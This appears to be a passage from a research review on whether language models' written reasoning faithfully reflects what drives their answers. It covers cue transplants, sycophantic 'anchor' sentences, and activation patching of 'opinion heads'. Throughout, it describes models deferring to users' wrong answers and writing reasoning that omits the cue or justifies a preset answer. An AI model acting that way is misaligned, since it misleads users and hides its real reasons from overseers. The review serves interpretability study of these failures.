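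In another test, the models passed the structure to an external program that calculated the answer. The share of answers that matched the structure before an edit but not after it then fell below 3% in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original problem was that the models had difficulty calculating the answer from the structure. But the external program also blocks the direct path, because the program now determines the answer. The test therefore can't show whether the models had struggled with the calculation or bypassed the structure. For the program traces, bypass seems more likely, since the largest Qwen model was the best at predicting outputs and the worst at following edits.

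The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This would be a problem for a doctor or teacher who wants to fix a model's decision by correcting its checklist. But the researchers could make corrections only where the model had filled in the structure wrongly, and those questions were probably harder.

If models rely less on their reasoning when they can solve a task directly, a cue should have less indirect effect on such tasks, even if it changes the reasoning just as much. These experiments did not include cues, so this remains a prediction. Researchers could test it by transplanting reasoning on questions that a model answers equally well with and without reasoning.

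### A cause, a justification or a by-product?

Zaman and Srivastava see written reasoning as an incomplete description of a process that it also helps to drive. A few sentences can't include everything in a large computation, and the cue may be among the things left out. The title *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reflects a similar view, that a cue can nudge the reasoning toward an answer without appearing in it.

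To support this view, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 texts per question and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* texts would acknowledge the cue. With the professor cue, it reached almost 0.9 for gemma-3-4b at *k* = 16. They argue that extra samples would not help if the omissions reflected real unfaithfulness. But the measure rises quickly even if acknowledgment is rare. A model that acknowledged the professor in 13% of its texts on every question would score 0.89 at *k* = 16, yet someone reading one text would find no mention of the cue 87% of the time. With the metadata and black-square cues, extra samples made little difference in most models.

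*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) argues that written reasoning can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. This can be true even when a cue has a positive indirect effect through the reasoning. For example, the model may have answered "open" because it had argued that an electrical path must be "unobstructed", but a reader would still not learn that the metadata had prompted that argument.

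The indirect effect can also be positive when the written reasoning only justifies an answer the model has already chosen. A model could settle on B as soon as it processes the cue and then write an argument that ends "So the answer is B." If an experimenter placed that text after the plain question, B would become more likely, and the indirect effect would be positive. Removing the last sentence would not fully solve the problem, because an argument written to defend B can favor B without naming it. To distinguish a justification from reasoning that led to the answer, the experimenter would need to know when the model settled on B.

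A third view is that the text is mostly a by-product of computation in the model's activations. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three explanations for why reasoning helps models: the words themselves, the hidden states behind them, and the extra computation that a longer text allows. On a set of school mathematics problems, corrupting the text while preserving the relevant hidden states did 4.9 points less damage than corrupting the hidden states while preserving the text. When the task was set up so that success depended on a written search plan, corrupting the text did more damage, by 1.9 points. Extra computation helped most on harder mathematics problems that benefit from trying many solutions.

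Wang concludes that researchers should study hidden states by default, but allows for exceptions. A positive indirect effect is compatible with this conclusion, because written words can affect an answer only through the hidden states the model computes from them. The two accounts differ only on influence that reaches the answer without changing the words, which counts as direct in a transplant.

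## At what point in the reasoning does the cue take hold?

Transplanting a complete text shows whether written reasoning carries some of a cue's effect, but not which sentences carry it. In the atmosphere example, each sentence might make the model slightly more likely to answer oxygen, or one sentence might turn an argument for nitrogen into one for oxygen. Researchers can look for the difference by transplanting only part of the text.

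### Cutting the text after each sentence

In a partial transplant, the experimenter takes the first *i* sentences of reasoning that a model wrote with the cue in its prompt and places them after the same prompt without the cue. The model then continues the reasoning and answers. Repeating this many times for each *i* gives a curve, C(*i*), the share of runs that end in the cued answer.

The curve starts at C(0), the ordinary uncued probability Y(0, M(0)), when no sentences are transplanted. Averaged over many cued texts, it reaches Y(0, M(1)) when the whole text is transplanted. Its total rise is therefore the natural indirect effect, 30 points in the earlier example, and its shape shows how that effect builds up as more sentences are transplanted.

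The experimenter could instead stop the reasoning at each cut and make the model answer immediately. This measures the answer the model would give at that point, whereas letting it continue measures the answer the reasoning is likely to reach. For example, if the first line of a calculation contains a mistake, nearly every continuation may end in the same wrong answer, even though the model could not yet produce that answer if it had to stop there.

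### Gradual drift on hinted questions

Macar and colleagues ran partial transplants on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B with questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They used cues such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", which always favored a wrong answer. The model answered each question 100 times with the cue and 100 times without it. On 40 questions, the cue raised the share of cued answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these, the researchers picked by hand one response that gave the cued answer without mentioning the cue. They then cut the response off after each sentence in turn and sampled 100 continuations from each point.

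The share of cued answers usually rose gradually through the text, rather than spiking at any one sentence. With 100 samples, the standard error at each cut is at most 5 points, so small bumps may be noise, but a jump of 50 points would be obvious. Across all the texts the model wrote, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often with the cue.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the cue biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes an earlier round of this work, with 30 questions. In that round, the sentences that did most to make the cued answer more likely also tended to be the ones the cue affected most. The cue also interfered with self-correction, but a test found no evidence that this explained the whole effect.

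### Sentences that commit the model

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked instead for single sentences that commit a model to a user's wrong answer. A sentence's importance is the model's accuracy when it continues from just before the sentence, minus its accuracy when it continues from just after. A sentence that lowers accuracy by at least 50 points is a sycophantic anchor, and one that raises it by at least 50 is a correct anchor. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) published a later version with the same main results at a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

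The questions came from school science exams. A single "I think it's X" rarely misled the models, so each question followed a conversation in which the user expressed doubts or described a personal stake. In one example, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user wrongly suggested tidal waves and sedimentation as the events typical of plate boundaries. The model favored the correct answer for four sentences, then cited the tsunami in the fifth and switched to the user's answer.

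The researchers tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: three distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Falcon-H1R-7B. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly more than half the time without pressure. Of the 509 conversations in the dataset, 101 have sycophantic answers and 408 have correct ones. Each cut has 20 continuations. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 87% of the sycophantic texts contained an anchor, compared with 13% of the correct ones. Sycophantic anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the text.

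Duszenko and colleagues infer that sycophantic reasoning depends on pivotal sentences, while correct reasoning is more distributed. But part of this contrast comes from the model's starting accuracy. If a model under pressure is right 80% of the time, accuracy has to fall 80 points over a text that ends in the wrong answer, which leaves room for a 50-point drop at a single sentence, but it has to rise only 20 points over a text that ends in the right answer.

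The number of anchors is also hard to reconcile with the definition. The study reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, more than 14 for each sycophantic text. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so 14 drops of at least 50 points would require it to recover by at least 600 points in between. In a text of average length, about 20 sentences, the other six would each have to raise accuracy from zero to 100%. Either these texts were much longer and accuracy swung wildly, in which case no single sentence committed the model to its answer, or the anchors were not counted according to the published definition.

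The researchers also trained small networks to predict, from activations at the end of each sentence, how strongly the model favored the correct answer over the user's. The predictions accounted for 74% of the variation in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 48% in the smallest model. This shows that the activations contain the model's current leaning, but it doesn't show what produced that leaning. The model computes the leaning from much the same activations when it answers a few words later.

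### Do the two findings conflict?

The two experiments measure different things on differently chosen texts.

| | Macar and colleagues | Duszenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | One sentence about a professor | A conversation ending in a wrong suggestion |
| Cue during the continuation | Removed | Still in the conversation |
| Continuations per cut | 100 | 20 |
| Texts | Only texts that never mention the cue | Texts may discuss the user |

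The last row could explain much of the difference. A sentence such as "the user thinks it is tidal waves, so I will go with that" would probably cause a jump, but Macar and colleagues excluded texts that mention the cue. In Duszenko's data, the word "user" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in correct ones. Such a sentence also has a larger effect when the user's suggestion is still in the prompt, the interaction described earlier.

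Keeping the cue in place also changes what the curve means. Duszenko's models had read the user's suggestion before the first sentence, so their starting accuracy includes its average effect. The later drops show how one run ended up worse than the average run under the same pressure. The curve in Macar's experiment, by contrast, starts from a model that has never seen the cue.

Gradual drift and committing sentences are therefore compatible. The same text can drift by 30 points and then jump by 50. A cue may also take effect more suddenly when it is discussed openly in the reasoning than when it is never mentioned, but testing this would require applying one procedure to both kinds of text.

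### Why the comparison needs a matched text without the cue

Any reasoning that approaches a conclusion makes that conclusion more likely, with or without a cue. Suppose a model answers B in 10% of its runs on a question with no cue. An experimenter takes a run that ended in B, cuts it after each sentence and lets the model continue from each cut. The share of B answers starts at 10% and ends near 100%, because the experimenter chose a run that ended in B. In runs that end in other answers, the share falls from 10% to about zero. Averaged over all runs, it is 10% at every cut.

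Macar and colleagues chose texts that ended in the cued answer, so their curves would have risen even if the cue had not affected those texts. The proper comparison is with texts the model wrote without the cue but that reached the same answer to the same question. The invented figures below illustrate this comparison.

| Share of the text transplanted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
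| Text written with the cue, ending in B | 10% | 30% | 50% | 75% | 98% |
| Text written without the cue, ending in B | 10% | 15% | 30% | 70% | 98% |

Halfway through, the cued text has raised the probability of B by 40 points and the matched text has raised it by 20, so only the remaining 20 points suggest that the cue made the reasoning lean toward B sooner. Because texts vary, the experimenter needs many of each kind. Macar and colleagues had already sampled 100 uncued answers per question, so they would have had matching texts wherever the model sometimes gave the cued answer without the cue, but they don't report this comparison.

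Matching shows whether the cue changes the timing, but not the size of its effect, because both curves must end near 100%. To measure that size, an experimenter would transplant a random sample of cued texts, whatever their answers, and average the curves. The average would rise only if the cue had changed the reasoning. The drop in "Wait" is less affected by the selection problem because it comes from comparing all the texts in both conditions, but it does not show when the cue acts.

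Sudden commitment is also common without any cue. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off ordinary reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. On competition mathematics problems, the largest one-sentence rise in gpt-oss-20b's confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They kept only texts in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by at least 50 points. This guaranteed a large total rise, but the rise could still have been spread over many sentences.

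The timing depended mainly on the model. Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of the text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Settling early is therefore not in itself a sign of sycophancy.

### Had the model settled before it began to write?

A partial transplant measures how much the text favors the cued answer, so a gradual curve does not prove that the model's answer formed gradually. Even if the answer was already fixed at B, the written reasoning could still add support for B one sentence at a time.

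Duszenko and colleagues tested for early commitment with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. At the last token of the prompt, the probe predicted later sycophancy with 55% to 68% balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance. At the anchor, this rose to between 73% and 78%. They conclude that sycophancy develops during the reasoning.

The evidence counts against the view that the prompt alone settles the outcome, but less strongly than they suggest. Accuracy in the smallest model is 68%, well above chance. The outcome of a run also depends on random draws made after the model reads the prompt. If the prompt alone sets the chance of agreeing with the user at 50%, no probe can predict before those draws whether the model will agree in a particular run.

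By the time the model reaches the anchor, the text also contains some of the relevant words. In a related test, a classifier that only counted words did about as well as the activation probe in the two Qwen models and better in Falcon. The activation probe had a large advantage, 15 points, only in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

Other studies without user opinions detect the model's answer much earlier. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on five small models just before the models began to reason about two-choice questions. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Scores exceeded 0.9 on most tasks but were only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) finds that models' final answers on MMLU are readable early in the reasoning,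 but less readable on harder questions.

These probes had an easier task than Duszenko's because they could succeed by detecting information the model already had about each question, whereas Duszenko's had to predict when a model would abandon a correct answer it could already give. Still, Macar's questions also come from MMLU, so early commitment remains possible there.

Cox and colleagues also pushed the model's activations toward the opposite answer as it wrote. In one case, the model then claimed that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player and drew a conclusion consistent with that claim. An influence that never appears in the text can therefore lead the model to write false premises.

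To separate the text's influence from the model's own leaning, an experimenter could stop the cued reasoning at each cut and make the model answer, both with and without the cue in the prompt. A large gap between the two sets of answers at the first cut would mean that the cue was already pushing the model toward B before the text did. If the gap then closed as the text grew, the answer would have come to depend on the written argument rather than directly on the cue.

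### Reasoning that resists the user and reasoning that makes excuses

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared six models' direct answers with their answers after written reasoning. The cue was either a user's opinion ("I think the answer might be…") or a Stanford professor's. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong suggestion on questions they had answered correctly without it.

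| Model | User's opinion, direct → reasoned | Professor's opinion, direct → reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% → 17.2% | 16.0% → 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% → 14.5% | 50.4% → 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% → 23.9% | 77.3% → 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% → 25.1% | 50.7% → 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% → 1.3% | 21.8% → 11.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% → 8.2% | 83.9% → 20.7% |

Reasoning reduced agreement in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are older models, and the result does not hold for all newer ones. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, reasoning made some models more likely and others less likely to abandon a correct answer for the user's wrong one.

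When models did defer after reasoning, the text often gave a justification. On questions with a right answer, the most common flaw was inconsistency, where the text supported another answer, or none, until the conclusion switched to the suggested one. Calculation errors and invented facts were rarer. On opinion questions, the models mostly gave one-sided arguments. An inconsistent text would produce a very different curve from Macar's, staying low until the conclusion and then jumping. If the experimenter removed that conclusion, most of the cue's remaining effect would probably be direct.

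Feng and colleagues also tracked the internal preference for the suggested answer in three open models. The preference was already present before the first word and grew or shrank as the model reasoned. But they had sorted the texts by final answer, so the group that answered correctly at once but deferred after reasoning was almost bound to show a shift toward the user's suggestion. Matched texts would address this selection problem too.

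*Talked Out of the Truth* compared how often models that work with images defer in their reasoning and in their answers. Three language models judged the two separately. The rates differed by an average of only 1.39 points when the pressure came with the question, and 0.77 when it came in a second turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of deferential reasoning followed by a correct answer, at 3.30% in a single turn. However, the judges saw both the reasoning and the answer, so one may have affected how they labeled the other.

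The study also gave three of the models the correct reasoning they had written without pressure, while keeping the pressure in the prompt. This transplant estimates Y(1, M(0)). It used only cases in which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure. It corrected 79.2% of the answers on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, but only 31.4% on yes/no questions about pathology images.

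Some answers might have recovered on a second try anyway, and reinserting the *pressured* reasoning would have shown how many. But most of the pathology answers stayed wrong even after the model's own correct reasoning, so the pressure affected them either after the reasoning ended or in a way that the reasoning text didn't show.

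## Which internal parts carry the user's opinion to the answer?

Researchers can trace an influence that doesn't appear in the written reasoning by using an activation as the mediator instead of a text. Most of these experiments make the model answer immediately, so the whole effect of the user's opinion is direct with respect to written reasoning. Researchers then look for the parts of the model that carry this effect.

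### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the token's residual stream. The model updates the residual stream in a sequence of layers (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's residual stream to compute the scores, or logits, that determine its answer probabilities.

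The user's opinion appears earlier in the prompt, so information about it must reach the last token before it can affect the answer. Only attention heads move information between tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and any number of them could carry this information.

### Patching in both directions

One way to find these parts is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. An early example is *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), by Jesse Vig and colleagues. Researchers have since used the same kind of substitution to find where models store facts.

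Suppose the mediator M is the output of one attention head at the last token. Copying its value from a run without the opinion into a run with the opinion produces Y(1, M(0)). The resulting change, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), is the total indirect effect. It measures how much of the opinion's effect depends on this head while the opinion is still in the prompt and can reach the answer through every other head. The reverse patch copies the head's output from the run with the opinion into the run without it, which produces Y(0, M(1)). The change from Y(0, M(0)) is the natural indirect effect, which measures how much of the effect the head can produce without the opinion in the prompt. The two effects differ if the head's influence on the answer depends on whether the opinion is in the prompt.

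Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, copied activations in both directions between runs of Llama-3.1-8B with and without the user's opinion. Patching activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it lowered sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse patch raised sycophancy to 47%. But they patched layer 32, the model's last, where the direct effect is zero in any model. Both versions of the indirect effect therefore equal the total effect, wherever the opinion entered the computation.

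### Separating the opinion from the answer

Patching an earlier layer does not entirely solve this problem, because any part that helps produce the answer will seem to mediate the opinion's effect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, by Sixing Chen and colleagues, therefore adds a control in which the answer changes without any user opinion.

In the paper's example, the model correctly answers D, helium. In the opinion run, the user says "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, and the model switches to B. In the label-swapped run, the user gives no opinion, but the researchers swap the letters of the two options, so helium becomes B and the model correctly answers B. A part that carries the opinion should matter only in the opinion run, whereas a part that retrieves the answer should matter in both.

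Chen and colleagues copied activations from the plain run into each of the other two and measured how far this restored the original letter. Let Δ be the logit of the letter chosen in the plain run minus the logit of the letter chosen in the other run. The normalized logit difference is:

(Δ after patching − Δ in the other run) / (Δ in the plain run − Δ in the other run)

For example, if Δ is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the opinion run and 1 after patching, the result is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the patch restored none of the original preference, and 1 means it restored all of it. The ratio is the total indirect effect divided by the total effect, on a log-odds scale, so it counts any interaction as mediated.

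The researchers first patched the last token's whole residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B, one layer at a time. In the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. In the opinion run, the effect began to rise around layer 12. Patching before layer 12 does little because the opinion has not yet reached the last token, and later layers can still bring it there from the user's sentence. The last token therefore already holds information about the opinion that affects the answer several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

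They then patched the heads one by one. In layers 0 to 16, a head's effect in the opinion run correlated only weakly (0.26) with its effect in the label-swapped run. Some of these heads had a large effect only when there was an opinion, and the researchers call them opinion heads. In later layers the correlation was 0.85, which suggests that those heads retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give.

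Further tests supported this division. Simple classifiers recovered the user's answer from the output of the opinion heads much better than they recovered the correct answer. From the later heads, they recovered the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run. Restoring the four strongest opinion heads to their plain-run values reduced sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. The starting rate was 100% because the researchers had kept only questions on which the opinion changed the answer. The signal was less concentrated in the other two models, where restoring ten heads reduced sycophancy to 18.6% in Mistral-7B and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B.

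The researchers also ablated heads by setting their output to zero. Ablation removes everything a head contributes, whereas patching replaces only what differs between the two runs. Removing a single opinion head in Llama raised accuracy in the opinion run by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy in the plain run by at most 6. In Mistral and Gemma, the largest gains were 16.0 and 17.8 points.

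### Other ways of stating an opinion

Chen and colleagues repeated the patching with other prompts to check whether these heads only copy the letter B, in which case they would be of little interest outside multiple-choice tests. The table compares the early heads' effects in Llama with those in the original experiment.

| How the user disagrees | Correlation with original effects | Shared heads among the ten strongest |
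|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to an open-ended question | 0.85 | 8 |
| Proposes a wrong answer after the model has answered correctly | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes the wrong answer without using its words or letter | 0.86 | 8 |
| Asks "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer | 0.27 | 4 |

In the third case, the user describes the answer instead of naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" instead of "hydrogen". Copying a word from the prompt would not produce the answer, but mostly the same heads were involved. None of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads met the usual criteria for heads that copy repeated text.

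The researchers suggest that opinion heads carry a pointer to the user's preferred option, which later heads turn into an answer. To test this, they moved a head's output from one open-ended question into an unrelated one. Moving the output of an answer-retrieval head made the first question's wrong answer much more likely. Moving an opinion head's output had only about one fifth the effect, as expected if it carries a pointer to something that isn't in the new prompt.

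The prompt "Are you sure?" works differently. Several of the heads that matter only for this prompt strongly encode the model's original, correct answer after the user expresses doubt, and the researchers infer that these heads suppress that answer. The evidence comes from two models, because Gemma had only 12 usable questions. If the inference is right, two sycophancy prompts can change an answer through largely different heads, and an estimate for one is weak evidence about the other.

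Part of the mechanism exists before the model is trained as an assistant. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after that training, using the bare statement "The answer is (B)" as the cue because the untrained version has no fixed user and assistant roles. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both versions. But the ten that were strongest after training had an average normalized effect of 0.116, up from 0.051 before training. The strongest retrieval heads hardly changed (0.118 and 0.117). Selecting heads by their strength after training tends to exaggerate an increase, but retrieval heads selected the same way showed no increase. Assistant training therefore seems to amplify a response to stated answers that the model had already learned from ordinary text.

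### Why other studies see a late change

Wang and colleagues describe sycophancy as emerging late. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream of an earlier layer, to see which answer the model would favor if it stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B, the runs with and without an opinion diverged around layers 16 to 19. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, used the same method on medical questions and found that the suggested answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B. These are the same layers at which Chen and colleagues found that answers first become readable.

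The results are compatible, because the logit lens detects information only once it has the form of an answer. If an opinion reached the last token at layer 12 as a pointer, the lens would not detect it until layer 17. The apparent late override of the model's knowledge would then be a retrieval step that the opinion had already biased.

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) paired factual questions with short persuasive passages supporting a wrong answer. In their Llama 3 model, one attention head in layer 17 accounted for much of the effect. This head copies whichever option it attends to, and the passages moved its attention from the right option to the wrong one. Restoring only its attention pattern raised the probability of the correct answer by 42.1 percentage points on average, compared with 47.3 for restoring its whole output.

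The researchers also traced the path backward. Patching certain earlier layers changed the answers too, but much less when they held the attention of the layer-17 head and others like it at its original values. The earlier layers therefore act largely through these later heads, which is stronger evidence for a chain than finding two groups of heads that each affect the answer.

However, the two studies place the earlier signal at different tokens. Chen and colleagues found the opinion at the last token, whereas Sun and colleagues found that persuasive passages altered the residual streams of the options. The options came after the passages, so they could take up information from them. A head's attention to an option depends on the residual streams of both the last token and the option. Both routes could therefore operate in the same model, and their relative contributions could depend on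 how the prompt is arranged.

Studies also disagree about how much the user's claimed expertise matters. Wang and colleagues found that claims of expertise changed sycophancy by no more than 4.4% in any of seven models. Joswin and colleagues found that a wrong hint from a board-certified physician cut Llama's accuracy to 15% on questions it had answered correctly, while the same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect. The claim of expertise came before the question in the first study and after it in the second, and the second used only medical questions. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time to find out which matters.

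### Does the model still register that the user is wrong?

Joswin and colleagues conclude that a physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model. They trained classifiers to predict the correct answer's letter from the last token's residual stream in runs without a hint, then tested them on runs with a hint. On questions where Gemma-2-9B had followed the hint, the classifiers' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

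Accuracy that low shows that the classifiers were still detecting a letter, usually the physician's. When the model answers correctly, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to output, so a classifier trained on those runs may learn to detect the upcoming output. It would then fail whenever the model followed a wrong hint, even if information about the right answer remained in another form or at another token.

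*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that such information does survive. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey measured how much each attention head's output differed between prompts where the user states a wrong answer and prompts where the user states the right one. A second measurement compared true and false statements with no user opinion. The two measurements shared between 40% and 87% of their top-ranked heads, with a median of 67%. Many of these heads also ranked highly when the model was told to lie.

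Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements stayed about the same (69% and 70%). Chen and colleagues instead reduced sycophancy by removing heads, and the difference may come from which prompts each study compared. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion. Both of Pandey's prompts contain an opinion, so heads that respond to any opinion cancel out, leaving the response to whether the opinion is right. A model could well have one group of heads that brings in the user's view and another that signals an error, in which case removing the first would reduce sycophancy and removing the second would raise it.

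Pandey's stronger claim, that models register the error and agree anyway, holds better in some models than in others. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 points, so in that model the heads seem to increase agreement rather than reduce it. The overlap also depends on the method. When Pandey ranked heads by activation patching, 10 of the top 15 were shared in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, which is more than chance would produce but too few to call a common circuit.

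### One weight matrix in ten of eleven models

In a 2026 conference paper, *Belief Without Justification*, Noël locates sycophancy in a different kind of component. A weight matrix is a fixed table of numbers that transforms a model's activations, stretching them more in some directions than in others. In ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, Noël found one MLP weight matrix whose most strongly stretched directions had a large influence on sycophancy. Weakening those directions reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 points, and strengthening them raised it by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs. The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the behavior was spread more widely. Chen and colleagues also found the opinion signal spread over more heads in Mistral than in Llama, but the same was true of Gemma.

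This need not conflict with the studies of attention heads, even though Sun and colleagues also patched the output of every MLP layer and found that these layers contributed much less than a few heads. Patching an activation and editing a weight test different things. The weights are the same whether or not the user states an opinion, so they cannot be a mediator in the sense used here. Only the activations they produce can differ between the two runs. Weakening a matrix shows that the model needs it to behave sycophantically, but not that the matrix passes on the opinion. To test that, a researcher would copy the matrix's output from the run without the opinion into the run with the opinion.

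Editing a matrix also changes how the model processes everything else. Noël's companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, reports that weakening a matrix aggressively can harm the model's other abilities, although one small Gemma model became both less sycophantic and better at reasoning.

A part can respond to the cue without mediating its effect on the answer. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied prompts that describe sycophantic personas. Removing the head whose attention shifted most in response to these prompts barely affected the model's outputs.

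### Is a part that mediates on the direct path?

Chen and colleagues' experiment can't show that opinion heads are the direct path, or that a model which uses them is bypassing its reasoning, because the model had no opportunity to reason in writing. In a model that reasons first, the same heads could bring the user's opinion into each sentence of the reasoning, which would be an influence mediated by the text, and again into the final answer, which would be a direct influence.

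An experimenter could separate the opinion's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. The first step is to replace the model's reasoning with reasoning written without the opinion, which leaves only the direct effect. Patching the attention heads that carry the opinion, only at the last token, would then show how much of the direct effect passes through those heads.

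An example from Joswin and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. Gemma-2-9B had to predict four values in the urine of a patient with untreated diabetes. It derived the same correct values with and without a physician's wrong hint, but with the hint it chose an option that contradicted them. One example can't show how often this happens, and in some of the other failures the paper describes, the reasoning supported the suggested answer.

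The choice of questions also limits what we can conclude about the opinion heads. Chen and colleagues studied only questions where at least one of three wrong opinions changed the answer, and used the most effective opinion for each question. In Llama, these were 32.8% of the questions the model could reliably answer. On the other two thirds, the heads might carry the user's view just as strongly while the model still retrieves the right answer. In that case, something other than these heads would determine whether the model adopts the user's view. Patching the same heads on questions where the wrong opinions didn't change the answer would help settle this, as would testing correct opinions.

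The researchers also patched in only one direction at this stage, from the plain run into the opinion run. The results show how much of the effect depends on the heads when the opinion is present. The reverse patch would show whether the heads' output can mislead the model when the prompt contains no opinion. It might if the pointer account is right, because the option the pointer picks out is still in the prompt.

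The models in that study have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Pandey's results suggest that larger models may be harder to analyze this way. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the output of all 57 shared heads with its average changed sycophancy by 3.5 points (confidence interval −10 to 17), but removing the associated signal from the residual stream raised it by 10.5 points. Pandey attributes the difference to other parts of the model carrying the same information.

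If two heads are redundant, patching only one may show no effect even though it is a mediator, and a single attention mask can mislead in the same way. Other parts of the model can also compensate for a patch, a problem that Sun and colleagues mention. A small effect from patching a single head is therefore weak evidence that the opinion does not pass through it.

Pandey also found signs of multiple routes in Qwen2.5-72B. Removing any one of 14 MLPs, out of 16 tested, changed the signal from the shared heads, but the size of that change did not predict how much the answer changed. Some MLPs barely affected the heads but had a large effect on the answer, so they must have influenced it by another route.

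Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, found a similar gap between controlling sycophancy and explaining it. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B to be sycophantic or not, rather than giving it a user's opinion. Pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction lowered its average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. About 3,000 connections between the model's parts were enough to transmit nearly all of this effect, but it took about 100,000 to reproduce most of the sycophancy caused by the instructions. The connections through which an experimenter can change a behavior may therefore be only a small part of those that normally produce it.

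The same study shows why the shares of different parts should not be added together. The researchers replaced all or part of the model's layer 20 activations under the sycophantic instruction with those from the other instruction. On 64 questions, they measured how much of the shift toward a sycophantic answer disappeared.

| What the researchers replaced | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|
| The component along the sycophancy direction | 29.73% |
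| Everything except that component | 48.51% |
| The complete activation | 80.80% |

The first two rows cover the whole activation without overlap, but they add up to 78.24%, not 80.80%. The component's share therefore depends on whether the researchers replace it first (29.73%) or last (80.80% − 48.51% = 32.29%). The difference is small here, but it may not be for other parts or models.

Even replacing the complete activation left 19.2% of the shift. The researchers replaced activations only at the response tokens, so later layers could still use the original instruction in the prompt.

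## How is the split used for shortcuts that involve no user opinion?

Experimenters can remove a user's opinion from a prompt without changing the question. Many other surface features are part of the question itself, such as the numbers in an arithmetic problem or the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. Experimenters can change these features but not remove them, and changing them often changes the right answer too.

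The graph therefore needs a different mediator, which is the content that determines the right answer. One path runs from the feature through this content to the model's answer. A model should use this path, because its answer should change when the right answer changes. A second path runs directly from the feature to the model's answer, and this is the shortcut. The metadata and black squares in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* were also surface cues, but the mediator there was the written reasoning.

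The graph also applies to option position. If nitrogen moves from A to C in the atmosphere question, a model that knows the answer should switch from A to C. Position then has a large effect on the letter the model picks, but all of that effect is mediated by the content of the options. To find the direct effect, an experimenter reorders the options and records which gas the model picks. If it picks nitrogen 90% of the time in position A and 70% in position C, the 20-point difference is the direct effect of position. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) cites several earlier studies of sensitivity to option order.

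### Changing the numbers but not the result

*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) applies this graph to arithmetic word problems. It separates each problem into its numbers, its operations (such as multiplication) and the rest of its wording. The numbers and operations determine the true result, which is the legitimate mediator. The table gives one of the paper's pairs for each effect.

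| Effect | Original problem | Changed problem | True result |
|---|---|---|---|
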